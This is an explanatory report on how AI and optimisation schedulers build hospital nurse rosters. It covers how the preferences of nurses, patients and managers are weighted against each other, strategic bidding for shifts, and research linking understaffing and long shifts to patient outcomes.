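# Whose preferences an AI scheduler serves when staff, patients and managers conflict

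## How a hospital roster is made and who has a stake in it

A hospital roster is the plan of which nurse works which shift over a period, usually a month. Wards run day and night all year, so some nurses have to work nights, weekends and public holidays. For a long time, a person made the roster on paper. Increasingly, a program called the scheduler proposes it, and a planner, usually the head nurse or ward manager, changes what looks wrong and approves the rest. Researchers call the task of assigning nurses to shifts under legal, staffing and personal constraints the nurse rostering problem.

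The nurses who work the shifts, the patients on the ward, and the managers responsible for its safety and budget all have a stake in the roster. Often no roster can give all of them what they want, so a person or a formula determines whose preferences go unmet.

### One ward, four weeks

The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan has about 620 beds, 760 nurses and 19 wards, and each ward keeps its own roster. Head nurses drew up the rosters by hand, which was slow. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that is meant to automate this work and is on trial in six wards.

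A ward there has between 15 and 40 full-time nurses and plans 28 days at a time. The roster is a grid with a row for each nurse and a column for each day. A roster for 30 nurses has 840 cells, each of which needs a shift or a day off. The ordinary day shift runs from 08:00 to 16:45, the evening shift from 16:00 to 00:45 and the night shift from midnight to 08:45. A long day shift ends at 20:15, and the scheduler must balance long days with an equal number of short evening shifts so that each nurse's hours average out. Early, late and short-night variants bring the total to eight kinds of working shift, compared with three in the textbook version of the problem.

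Other countries divide the day differently. In *I don't think there's necessarily a one size fits all* (Barker, Griffiths and Dall'Ora, 2025), staff in England describe day shifts from 7:00 to 19:30 and night shifts from 19:00 to 7:30, with half an hour of overlap for handing over patients. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full-time nurse in Switzerland works 42 hours a week in shifts of a little over eight hours, though most nurses there work part-time.

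Labour law and contracts limit how shifts can be assigned. In Yamanashi, a nurse typically works 20 of the 28 days, has the other eight off, and may not work more than five or six days in a row. The count of consecutive days carries over from one roster to the next, so the scheduler also has to check the end of the previous roster. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scheduler for 156 nurses at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, where the limit is five shifts in a row, with at least 11 hours of rest between shifts.

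The ward also needs enough nurses on each shift. Coverage is the number of nurses on a shift compared with the number required. The Yamanashi wards set that requirement separately for each day, each kind of shift and each group of nurses (senior, intermediate, novice). The groups matter because eight novices cannot replace a team that includes a few experienced nurses. Planners call this balance of experience and qualifications the skill mix. Some wards also give each nurse a skill level and accept a shift if either the headcount or the total of the levels is high enough. Ideally, a novice shares shifts with her mentor, and the head nurse never wants certain pairs of colleagues on the same shift.

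The requests come last. Each records a nurse's wish to work, or not to work, a given shift or day. In the test rosters that Nabeshima and colleagues modelled on their hospital, requests fill 10% of the cells, or 84 of the 840 on a thirty-nurse ward. Because the scheduler treated those requests as binding, 60% of the test rosters had no solution until it was allowed to break some rule.

### Rules, wishes and the score

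A scheduler needs rules for which demands it may break and how large a penalty each breach carries. The clearest worked example is a contest for scheduling programs, with rules set out in *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015). Researchers still use the contest as a test bed.

A hard constraint is a rule that no roster may break. In the competition, a nurse cannot work two shifts on one day, and no shift may fall below its minimum number of nurses. A roster with one nurse too few on Tuesday night therefore does not count as a solution, even a poor one.

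A soft constraint is a wish or target that the scheduler may break at a stated penalty. If a nurse asks not to work on Friday, the program can still put her on Friday, but the roster then scores 10 points worse. That 10 is a weight, which sets how much one aim counts against the others. Each shift in the competition also has an optimal number of nurses above the minimum, and each nurse short of that number adds a 30-point penalty. A split weekend, where a nurse whose contract promises whole weekends works only the Saturday or only the Sunday, also adds 30 points.

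The objective function adds up these penalties, and the scheduler looks for the roster with the lowest total. Suppose a Friday shift has its minimum number of nurses but is one short of its optimum. Calling in a nurse who wanted the day off adds 10 to the total and removes 30, so a program that minimises the total calls her in. If filling the gap meant overriding four such requests, the program would leave the gap. With three requests, the two options would have equal penalties. No number of granted requests can justify going below the minimum, because it is a hard constraint.

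Ceschia and colleagues report a score of 1,695 points for a small four-week roster. Seven refused requests to avoid a shift account for 70 of those points, and eight gaps where a nurse was missing account for 240. Most of the rest comes from runs of shifts or days off that are too long or too short.

Whether a demand is hard or soft is a choice. In Yamanashi, the limit on consecutive working days exists in both forms, as a strict ceiling and as a softer one that the scheduler tries to respect. A request is worth 10 points in the competition, but in Yamanashi it counts mainly as a hard constraint.

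### What nurses, patients and managers want

Barker and colleagues interviewed 17 nursing staff, five ward or nurse managers and six directors in five National Health Service trusts, which run England's public hospitals. Nurses wanted to know their shifts early and to have some regularity. A mixture of day and night shifts left them disoriented and made it hard to plan a life outside work. One nurse, who hardly slept between two consecutive long days, asked to work Monday and Wednesday instead of Monday and Tuesday, and the ward refused. Another worked mostly nights because her husband worked days and someone had to be with the baby. Because nurses need different rosters, a scheduler that gave everyone the same mix of shifts would suit some of them badly.

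Nurses also compare rosters. One told the interviewers that she would happily skip weekends, but that this would be unfair because someone else would have to work them.

Patients need enough nurses, with the right skills, who are not exhausted. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* found that nurses and midwives also want rosters that reduce fatigue and allow good care. But the interests of patients and staff can conflict. The English interviewees thought a thorough handover, which protects the patient, needs half an hour, and this makes somebody's twelve-hour shift longer. None of the 28 people interviewed were patients, so the study describes what patients want from a roster only as staff and directors see it.

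"Management" covers two groups. A ward manager has to cover the ward, keep sickness down and stop people leaving. One said that three qualified nurses had moved to another trust because they could not get fixed days for childcare. One also reported that sickness on the ward fell from a double-digit percentage to about 2.3% once the manager knew the staff and planned around their wishes. These are a manager's own figures, and other changes on the ward may have contributed. Planning also takes time, an average of 32 hours for each monthly schedule made by hand at the Taiwanese hospital.

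Directors put patient safety first, then saving money. They like early rosters because a gap found weeks ahead can be offered to the in-house pool of temporary nurses, whereas a late one may need an agency. Because nurses were scarce, directors had also begun to allow night-only contracts, which one trust had previously refused. "We're in a buyers' market," one director explained, meaning that the nurses were the buyers. Directors may therefore become less willing to grant requests once the shortage ends.

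Cost, patient care and staff satisfaction conflicted in a simulated week on one hospital unit. Patel, Deodhar and Birru (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm for Healthcare Workforce Scheduling*, scored rosters separately on each and picked one that balanced the three. It met 98% of the required coverage but was short of staff for a few hours at the start of the second and third days, when several employees had asked not to work. Adding staff would have closed the gap, but Patel and colleagues count every worker above the ideal number as a cost.

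### From paper to software

A planner who rosters by hand knows things that no form records, such as who is caring for a sick parent. But Gerlach and colleagues point out that rostering by hand is slow and open to favouritism. One early remedy was the cyclical roster, a fixed pattern that repeats every few weeks, which hospital administrators were already discussing in the 1960s. Another was self-scheduling, where the team fills in the roster together. Nursing journals took up the idea in the 1980s. Self-scheduling gives nurses more control, but it can also leave unpopular shifts empty and cause conflict between colleagues who want the same day off.

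Mathematicians have published papers on optimising rosters since the 1970s. By 2004 researchers had tried most of the tools then available, from exact mathematical programming to genetic algorithms, which combine pairs of decent rosters to look for better ones. *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems* (Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods that are still central. Mixed-integer programming looks for the roster with the best score and works well when the rules can be written as sums and limits. Constraint programming handles complicated conditional rules better and concentrates on finding any roster that satisfies the rules.

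Much commercial software used a simpler method. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity*, a study of resident doctors, not nurses, describes an older program that filled shifts one at a time in a fixed order of priority. Senior residents then used a spreadsheet to find imbalances and corrected them by hand. The replacement schedules the whole month at once. This matters for fairness because a program that never revises its early assignments can leave the last, worst shifts to whoever remains.

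Recent systems add features that earlier schedulers lacked, such as forecasts. The prototype in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) predicts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent. It then suggests changes to an existing roster one shift at a time, such as giving a nurse the day off when her early shift looks overstaffed. Each suggestion comes with a short reason, and the planner accepts or declines it.

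A scheduler can also score each nurse. Shia and colleagues trained a model on 1,872 quarterly records of individual nurses to predict how much work each could take on. Their scheduler also calculates a fatigue score, which rises faster with each additional shift, and a professionalism score that draws on appraisals, experience, certificates, patient satisfaction and cooperation with colleagues. An appraisal can thus affect which shifts a nurse gets, and she could not learn this from any request form.

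Most recently, researchers have begun testing schedulers that take requests in conversation. In *MAPLE* (2026), a planner built on a language model revises a one-week roster for 38 nurses as requests arrive in plain English. One request is for a further day off for "the nurse from the first off-duty preference", which the planner has to match to a nurse in an earlier request. *ASTOR* (2026) tests whether language models can turn the wording of a request into a suitable weight. Both are experiments on benchmark problems, and neither shows how well such an assistant would work on a ward.

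Nobody has a good count of how far this has spread. The closest is a review of AI in managing nursing staff by Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad (2026), in *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, which narrowed 620 records to 28 publications, 14 of them primary studies. Machine learning was the most frequent technology, especially for predicting demand. Optimisation was common in rostering, and work on generative AI was still exploratory. Only four of the primary studies concern scheduling. One, from South Korea, describes a scheduler in routine use, two are pilots, and the fourth is the interview study by Barker and colleagues, which includes no AI system.

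Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad nonetheless call scheduling the most mature use of AI in their field. But none of the four scheduling studies in their own table reached the top grade, which requires a system to be in routine use and its effects to have been rigorously measured. They also excluded programs that run on fixed mathematical rules, which probably removed a good deal of ordinary rostering software. An update of their search in August 2026 found nothing to add, although Shia and colleagues had published a before-and-after study in July. The review is therefore more useful for learning what researchers publish about AI than for learning which systems hospitals use.

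### Three ways into the same program

The scheduler represents nurses, patients and managers differently, so they are not on equal terms. A nurse is a row in the grid with some requests attached. Her preferences have to fit the request format, which in the competition allows her to list only shifts and days she would rather not work.

The scheduler represents patients' needs as the minimum or ideal number of nurses for a shift, which someone other than the patients chooses. In Yamanashi, the head nurse chooses it. Nabeshima and colleagues remark that head nurses sometimes set idealistic requirements, and that these, together with staff absences, are one reason the scheduler so often finds no roster that obeys every rule. The number can be too high for the staff available or too low for the patients, and the program treats it the same way in either case.

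Managers configure the program, so they don't need a row in the roster or to make requests. They, or the engineers who work with them, decide which rules are hard constraints, how many nurses each shift needs and how much weight each aim gets. A planner can still change the resulting roster by hand. Even the hospital's costs affect the roster only if someone decides to include them. For example, the competition sets no penalty for nurses above the optimal number, while Patel and colleagues penalise each one.

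Such choices can change whose interests come first. In the competition, a roster cannot break minimum staffing, while a request is worth 10 points. When a Yamanashi test roster proves impossible, the scheduler relaxes its hard constraints in a set order of priority that ranks nurses' requests above daily staffing numbers.

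## How nurses' wishes become data

Suppose a nurse wants Saturday the 14th off because her sister is getting married. The scheduler can't use a sentence like that, so the nurse has to fit her request into the fields on the hospital's form, and some of the information is usually lost.

In Yamanashi, Nabeshima and colleagues store each request as a nurse, a date and a shift, labelled as a shift she wants or one she wants to avoid. A nurse who asks to keep Saturday free for a wedding needs a second request if she also wants to avoid Friday's evening shift, which runs past midnight. The two records aren't linked, so if the scheduler can't meet every request, it may grant the Friday one and refuse the Saturday one, which doesn't help her.

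Many wishes aren't tied to a date. In *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) quote a team leader in a German retirement community whose staff disagreed about how many days to work in a row. One wanted no more than four, while others preferred a block of seven. A form that accepts only dates can't record either preference. As early as 1976, *Scheduling Nursing Personnel According to Nursing Preference* described a scheduler whose objective function scored the length of each run of working days and the pattern of rotation, as well as requests for days off.

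Another approach is to score whole weeks. Li, Aickelin and Burke (2006) did this in *A Component Based Heuristic Search method with Adaptive Perturbations*, for rosters at a large UK hospital that allowed just under 500 weekly shift patterns, of which a nurse's contract usually permitted 50 to 100. Each pairing of a nurse with a pattern has a score, called a preference cost, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (unacceptable), and the scheduler looks for the lowest total. Five days in a row and five scattered days are different patterns, so they can have different scores. But the score combines the nurse's own preferences with her recent patterns and the pattern's general attractiveness. Nobody can tell from a 60 alone whether, for example, she dislikes nights or she worked last weekend and it is someone else's turn.

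### From a menu option to a penalty

The most exact account of how wishes entered on a form become part of a formula comes from research on doctors' rosters. In *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen (2025) describe a web application they built, where physicians enter their preferences and a mixed-integer program makes the roster. A cardiology department already uses it, and they also tested it on data from two other departments. The program mainly assigns duties, which are special tasks such as night duty or a day in the catheterisation lab.

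A duty-specific preference concerns one duty on one day. A weekly preference covers a set of duties and shifts in a given week, such as all the evening work. The physician rates both as strongly desired, desired, indifferent or undesired, and duty-specific preferences can also be rated "impossible". For weekend preferences, she states once for the whole period whether she would rather work fewer weekends with several duties on each, or more weekends with one duty on each.

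Each department decides which of these to offer and how often a physician may use them.

| Department | What a physician can enter | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | Duty-specific preferences, with all five options | "Undesired" ten times a month, "impossible" on three days a month |
| Cardiology | Duty-specific preferences for weekends and public holidays, with all five options; weekly preferences for morning, day, evening and night work; weekend preferences | "Impossible" twice per planning period |
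| Orthopaedics and trauma surgery | Duty-specific preferences: desired, indifferent or undesired | "Undesired" on at most half of all days, and at most half of weekend days and holidays |

"Impossible" becomes a hard constraint. The program has a variable for each physician and duty, equal to 1 if she gets the duty and 0 if she doesn't, and "impossible" fixes it at 0. A doctor in internal medicine with a wedding to attend could use one of her three "impossible" days and be certain to be off duty, without telling anyone why. In orthopaedics she could only mark the day "undesired", which didn't guarantee she would get it off.

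Every other option changes a score. The program adds up several amounts for each possible assignment:

score = bonus for filling an optional duty − penalty for lacking a desired qualification − penalty for too little rest after the previous roster ± the physician's preference

The scheduler then searches for the roster with the highest total score. As in the nurse rostering competition, it assigns someone a shift she marked "undesired" when filling the gap is worth more than honoring her preference. Weekend preferences also become a count of violations. Giving three duties in a weekend to a physician who wants one counts as two violations, while giving one duty to a physician who wants several counts as one.

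In the test rosters for March to June, the program granted about half of the wishes for particular duties in internal medicine, whether physicians had marked them desired (130 of 253) or strongly desired (48 of 96). In cardiology, which is badly short of staff and puts coverage ahead of preferences, it granted 39% of strongly desired duties (36 of 93) but only 19% of desired ones (12 of 64).

### What Swiss nursing staff asked for

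Nurses would like a scheduler to use much more information than these menus can record. Renggli and colleagues ran four focus groups in German-speaking Switzerland in May and June 2024, with 21 nurse managers, permanent nurses and temporary nurses from hospitals, home care and nursing homes. All of them volunteered after seeing a flyer, so people with strong feelings about rosters may be overrepresented.

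Eighteen of the 21 stressed fairness and participation, and 16 wanted flexibility and autonomy, especially the chance to swap shifts or schedule themselves. Many wanted stable weekends. They also wanted the software to account for who avoids late shifts on certain days, who works part-time and who spends part of the week mentoring, and to leave time for lunch in home care. Some hoped that it would be neutral and ease arguments about the roster. Eight worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight.

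One member of the research team then matched five broad problems to methods. The researcher chose mixed-integer programming for scheduling as a management tool and for work-life balance, where it applies penalties for breaking a preference. The researcher chose constraint programming for fairness, which involves complicated conditions, and genetic programming for sudden absences. Genetic programming evolves solutions by repeated variation and selection. The last match was reinforcement learning, which improves a program through rewards and penalties, for home care, where the clients keep changing.

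Some of these matches are weak. The researchers match fairness to constraint programming in their table of methods, but credit mixed-integer programming with fair shift allocation in their abstract. When they tried reinforcement learning on shift assignments, it failed to settle on a solution after a million rounds of training. They also tried mixed-integer programming on a training unit with 35 staff, with penalties for unwanted shifts. They reported how many people ended up on each shift, but not how many preferences the roster met.

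The table has no row for transparency or participation, even though participation was among the most common demands. Nurses wanted an explanation of the roster and a say in making it, and a better search algorithm provides neither. The table also has no row for swaps, which come up only as something reinforcement learning might learn to arrange. Work-life balance has a row, but the penalty can only cover what a nurse manages to put on a form. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to capture preferences accurately. They note that people don't always know what they want, but that software that decides for them risks being paternalistic.

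### What the form leaves out

The app that Uhde and colleagues designed deliberately had no field for reasons, because they wanted staff to talk to each other when requests clashed. One team of about 15 people in the retirement community tried it for nine months in 2019. Some kept using the old paper notebook too, because they could give a reason there. One nurse said that her reasons were nobody else's business, but that she wrote them down so people would see the request was important. She also knew that giving a reason could backfire, since a concert would lose to a colleague's doctor's appointment. When the interviewer asked if that made the concert less important, she said it certainly did for others, but not for her.

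For an earlier study, *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses, one of whom did not want to tell everybody why she wanted to swap a shift. But a scheduler that ranked requests by need would need both her reason and details of her personal circumstances. Childcare is more urgent for a single parent than for someone whose spouse is at home, and a concert matters more if it is a date that might lead to a family. The hospital would have to collect such details about everyone, or the scheduler would give a request for time off for a wedding the same priority as one for a lie-in.

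Nurses never submit other wishes at all. In the nine-month trial, eleven people made 105 requests and five others made none. The most active user made 26, more than ten of her colleagues combined. The limit was at first three requests a month and later five, but only five people averaged more than one a month, so it was hardly the obstacle. One nurse who saw her partner only every second weekend made a single request in the whole period. She said she was too proud to ask, though she didn't think her colleagues would object. Another worked on her birthday, a Sunday, and had not dared to mention it because she had already swapped a different weekend. Her team leader was shocked and started a birthday calendar.

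Both team leaders had to push people to ask for time off. Some staff checked their colleagues' requests first and moved their own plans to another date, so the request they entered in the app was already a compromise. Others waited for the roster before making even important private plans. Nobody used the app's tool for resolving conflicts, and the staff said there had been no conflicts.

However, the researchers picked this unusually friendly team for its good working climate, and on most days it had enough staff for two qualified nurses to be off at once. On a ward with fewer spare staff, nurses may well ask for more than they need.

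Agency staff have even less opportunity to make requests. In the model that Li and colleagues used, a first stage checks whether the ward has enough nurses and adds agency nurses if it doesn't. The scheduler shares out the weekly patterns according to preference only after that. In the cardiology department, doctors from other departments or external staff cover the duties that the program leaves empty in a roster built around other people's requests.

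### Why it pays to exaggerate

A nurse who does ask has to decide how honest to be about the strength of her request. Suppose Anna and Ruth both want the same Saturday and Sunday off, and the ward can spare only one of them each day. Anna values Saturday off at 20 points and Sunday off at 10, and Ruth values them the other way round. The scheduler gives each day to whoever marked it more strongly and draws lots if they marked it equally.

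| What they mark | Average value to Anna | Average value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 20 | 20 |
| Ruth marks both days "strong", Anna is honest | 10 | 25 |
| Both mark both days "strong" | 15 | 15 |

If Anna and Ruth are both honest, each gets the day she cares about. If Ruth marks everything "strong", she keeps her Sunday and has an even chance of getting Saturday too, at Anna's expense. Anna's best response is to do the same. Each does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but when both exaggerate, both end up worse off than if they had been honest. Their marks also no longer distinguish strong wishes from weak ones.

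There are hints of this in practice, but no proof. The German app originally had a "priority" button for the most important request of the month. Uhde and colleagues removed it after two planning rounds because the staff said that all their requests were usually high priority. The staff could have been exaggerating, but they hesitated to ask for anything, so their few requests may really have been important.

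The cardiology figures are similarly ambiguous. Physicians there marked more duties "strongly desired" than "desired", while those in internal medicine, where the stronger mark brought no visible advantage, did the opposite. This fits the idea that people exaggerate when it helps them. But the cardiologists could only enter these preferences for weekends and holidays, when they probably cared more anyway.

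### Caps, budgets and bids

The simplest remedy is to ration the strong marks. If Anna and Ruth have one each and use it on the day they care about most, they get the same result as under honest reporting, and neither gains by moving her mark. But a cap gives everyone the same number of marks, regardless of how many important dates they have that month. It also leaves an incentive to misreport in some cases. If Ruth finds out that nobody else wants Sunday off, she can leave Sunday unmarked and use her strong mark to compete for Saturday.

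A budget of points is a finer version of the same idea. De Grano, Medeiros and Eitel (2009), in *Accommodating individual preferences in nurse scheduling via auctions and optimization*, had nurses bid points for shifts and rest days. An optimisation model then gave each shift to the highest bidder as far as the hospital's requirements allowed. According to *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), the process had to be iterative because each nurse's preferences changed with those of the others. A form filled in once a month would not capture those changes.

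The best evidence on how people bid comes from business schools, where students have long used points to compete for places on courses. Sönmez and Ünver (2010), in *Course Bidding at Business Schools*, show that a student's bid need not reflect how much she wants a course. If she expects little competition for it, she should bid little, however much she wants it, and save her points for a course that others want too. Some schools explained this in their bidding instructions, but one, which gave each student 100 points per semester, told students that their bids expressed the strength of their preferences. Bids have to reveal what students want and also settle who gets a place, and these two roles conflict. Krishna and Ünver (2005), in *A Field Experiment on Course Bidding at Business Schools*, argue that using bids for both can cause an avoidable loss of efficiency. Sönmez and Ünver propose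 asking students for their preferences separately from their bids.

On a ward, this could hurt the nurse with the wedding on the 14th. If none of her colleagues want that day off, she might sensibly bid 5 points on it and 95 on Easter Sunday, which she wants less but everybody wants. If the scheduler then uses bids as weights, it will treat Easter as nineteen times as important to her. If somebody falls ill and the ward needs one more nurse on the 14th, her request would be among the first the scheduler drops.

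Some theorists expect people to bid strategically and design systems that work anyway. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), each participant has a fixed budget of credits that she can't save, trade or spend elsewhere. Her chance of winning an item equals her share of the credits bid on it, so if she bid 60 credits and a colleague bid 40 for the same Saturday, she would have a 60% chance of getting it. Even if people bid dishonestly, the system guarantees participants a certain level of total benefit at every equilibrium, meaning every situation where nobody could do better by changing her own bids. But a nurse who wants nothing in May loses that month's credits.

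Credits that carry over would let a nurse skip May and bid for a week in August. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) studies such credits for a shared resource that people compete for over many rounds. Each person starts with credits in proportion to their fair share and chooses when to spend them, but requests that span several rounds must meet a minimum price. The model has a single resource, however, while a roster has dozens of shifts that depend on one another.

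A mechanism can also limit how much anyone gains by lying about their preferences. The one in *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) does this for bundles of items, which are closer to a month of shifts, and gives people who report the same preferences the same chances. But its construction starts from an idealised economy with a very large number of participants, and a ward has a few dozen nurses at most.

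Some people try to game even a well-designed mechanism. In *Assigning Course Schedules* (2018), 1,736 students stated their preferences over whole packages of tutor groups, under a system that replaced first-come, first-served registration. Of the 169 who answered a survey afterwards, 85.8% said they had reported their preferences truthfully and about 10% said they had not. The true share who misreported may be higher, since fewer than one in ten students replied and those who had misreported had some reason not to admit it.

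## How patients' interests enter the roster

Patients don't fill in request forms, and most of them reach the ward after the planner has finished the roster. The planner knows only roughly how many patients to expect and how ill they usually are. The scheduler therefore represents patients' interests indirectly, through minimum numbers of nurses, rules about skills, estimates of how much care the ward will need, and limits on how tired a nurse may get.

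### Numbers, skills and forecasts

Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi (2026) describe these stand-ins for patients' interests in unusual detail in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots*. Their model schedules nurses' shifts together with the work of robots that carry supplies or disinfect rooms. They tested it only on invented hospitals, so the paper gives a clear example of a design but no evidence about care.

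Every ward and shift in the model has a minimum headcount as a hard constraint. Where a sensitive skill requires an expert, the expert's presence can be a hard constraint too. The model can meet other skill requirements in different ways, such as with a few experts or a larger number of experienced nurses. A robot relieves nurses of support work only when it completes a task, and it never counts towards specialised clinical skills. A nurse who supervises a robot counts as partly unavailable to patients.

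The model also forbids a morning shift straight after a night shift and limits how many nights each nurse works. These rules protect patients from tired nurses, whether or not the nurses want the rules. Some of the German care staff liked to work seven days in a row, which the Taiwanese hospital's five-day limit would forbid.

It is harder to say how many nurses a shift needs. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018) found in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* that registered nurses at one English hospital trust provided an average of 2.9 hours of care per patient per day on a respiratory ward and 9.6 on a high-care kidney ward. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* used patients' illnesses to calculate that patients in eight Catalan hospitals needed 4.5 hours of nursing a day, but they had 2.6. A scheduler that took the usual staffing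 as its target would treat that shortfall as normal.

Hospitals usually estimate staffing needs from nursing tasks, patients' dependency or a manager's judgement. Ketzer, Musy and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover*, point out that these methods often miss things the nurses on the shift would notice. They add that hospitals rarely use nurses' own workload ratings to decide staffing.

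Even a good estimate goes out of date. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi simulated a week with a surge in demand and a sudden absence. Replanning every day reduced the shortage of nursing skills by about 3% compared with fixing the whole week in advance. Frequent replanning may help patients, but nurses want to know their shifts weeks ahead.

### When requests can outweigh a missing nurse

In the nurse rostering competition, a roster must meet the minimum staffing level no matter how many nurses' requests it denies, but granting four requests outweighs falling one nurse short of the optimal level.

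Above the hard minimums, Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi allow shortages of skill but multiply each one by three priority factors:

shortage penalty = missing nurses × ward factor × shift factor × skill factor

If the factors were 3 for intensive care, 2 for nights and 5 for critical-care skills, one missing critical-care nurse on an intensive care night shift would add 30 points. One missing general nurse on a shift where every factor was 1 would add 1 point.

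These penalties make up one score, and nurses' preferences go into a second, along with overtime, night shifts, uneven workloads and the robots' energy use. A hospital could weight the two scores and add them together, but nurses' requests could then still outweigh patients' interests. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi mainly use another method, where a manager sets a limit on the total shortage and the scheduler looks for the best second score within it, so granting requests can't push the shortage over that limit.

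In one test with 30 nurses, the scheduler first optimized only the second score, and the resulting roster had a shortage of 118 points. A tighter limit on the shortage reduced it to 96 points without making the second score any worse. The first roster therefore gave patients worse cover than the second score required, because the scheduler was not set to reduce the shortage. Reducing the shortage to 68 points made the second score about 6% worse.

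However, the budget limits only the total, so the scheduler can reduce a shortage on one ward and allow a larger one on another, or trade nursing for something else. The shortage score also includes robot tasks left undone. In a test with 20 nurses, planning nurses and robots together cut the total from 59.5 points with nurses alone to 53.7, but the shortage of nursing skills rose from 39.3 to 47.3. The score improved because the robots completed more tasks, even though patients had less of the nursing they needed. This was a single invented case, and the solver had not proved either roster the best possible. It still shows why protecting the cover on a particular shift requires a hard minimum for that shift.

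### Understaffing and deaths

How large these penalties should be depends on how much harm a missing nurse does. In the systematic review *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, seven of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to lower mortality, usually with small effects. The difference was far larger in the Catalan study of 183,085 patients, where those who received more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed had a 59% lower risk of dying in hospital than those who received less.

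Extra nurses probably don't account for all of that. Sicker patients need more nursing, which makes it harder for a ward to reach 90%, so the well-covered patients may have been healthier to begin with. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem but seldom removes it.

A better test compares the same ward on different days, because the building, doctors and usual kind of patient stay roughly the same. Griffiths and colleagues did this for 138,133 patients on 32 wards over three years. A patient's hazard of death (the rate at which patients die) was 3% higher for each of the first five days they spent on a ward with less registered-nurse time than that ward's average. The researchers found no link between staffing and how ill patients were on arrival, which makes it less likely that short-staffed days simply had sicker patients. Adjusting for weekends made little difference to the result.

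In the same study, each extra hour of registered nursing per patient was associated with a 3% lower hazard of death, while extra hours from nursing assistants made no significant difference. A scheduler whose skill-mix rules count an assistant as a nurse could therefore meet its coverage target without giving patients the same protection.

Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, used the same approach with 626,313 patients in four English trusts. They found an 8% higher hazard of death for each day short of registered nurses. They estimated that raising nurse and assistant staffing to the ward's average on every short day would have prevented 6,527 of 31,885 deaths, at a staff cost of £2,778 for each additional year of life in full health. But they assumed that understaffing caused the whole difference in deaths,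 which an observational study can't prove.

The same figures complicate the case for giving the sickest patients the largest priority factors. Extra staff for patients who arrived with the most worrying vital signs would have cost £9,848 per healthy year gained, compared with £3,820 for less acute patients. Saville and colleagues suggest that the sickest may have less potential to benefit. They grouped patients by vital signs, not by ward, so their figures don't show how much weight intensive care should get.

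The time of day may matter too. In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) studied 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine Japanese hospitals. Patients had 20% higher odds of dying in hospital if their day shifts had less nursing time than was typical for the ward. For evenings and nights, the odds were 4% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. These results don't establish that nights can safely be short-staffed, because the study treated everything from 5 pm to 9 am as one period, and an earlier Swiss study found the extra risk in the evening, not the morning.

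None of this research tested a scheduler. Shia and colleagues did test one, but they did not measure patient outcomes. Safety complaints, like those from nurses at the American hospital chain HCA, can't show how often patients come to harm.

### Long shifts that nurses like

The conflict over long shifts is harder because nurses often want the roster that may be worse for patients. Twelve-hour shifts can mean working three days a week instead of five. Some nurses choose or accept them to ease problems with childcare, according to the review *Nurses' experiences and preferences around shift patterns*.

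In *The Longer The Shifts For Hospital Nurses*, Stimpfel, Sloane and Aiken (2012) analysed a survey of 22,275 nurses at 577 hospitals in four American states. They grouped the nurses by the length of their last shift and compared each group with those who had worked eight or nine hours.

| Last shift | Satisfied with schedule | Odds of burnout | Odds of intending to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 hours | 85% | baseline | baseline |
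| 10–11 hours | 82% | 58% higher | 55% higher |
| 12–13 hours | 88% | 11% higher | 45% higher |
| More than 13 hours | 84% | 170% higher | 157% higher |

Many of the satisfied nurses were also burned out. In the group that had worked more than 13 hours, 84% were satisfied with their schedule and 56% had a high burnout score, so at least 40% must have been both. (The paper's raw burnout percentages don't fully match its odds, so this is approximate.)

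Patients were less happy where more nurses worked the longest shifts. Where the share of nurses working more than 13 hours was 10 percentage points higher, the share of patients who said they sometimes or never got help as soon as they wanted it was about two points higher. For shifts of 12 to 13 hours, the same comparison gave a difference of only 0.3 points.

Burnout doesn't rise steadily with shift length in the table. It is highest for shifts of 10 to 11 hours and those above 13 hours. Hospitals typically schedule shifts of eight or 12 hours, so many of these shifts probably ran over. Overtime may therefore cause much of the harm that the paper's title attributes to long shifts. A nurse could sincerely like her three 12-hour days and still be worn out by the evenings when she can't leave on time.

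An English survey, *Cross-sectional examination of the association between shift length and hospital nurses job satisfaction*, partly supports this. Among nurses who worked beyond their contracted hours, 22% rated the quality of care as poor, compared with 16% of those who didn't. The gap by shift length was slightly smaller, with 21% of nurses on shifts of 12 hours or more rating care as poor, compared with 16% of those on shifts of eight hours or less. But the English nurses on the longest shifts were less satisfied with their schedules, so the American preference for long shifts may not hold everywhere.

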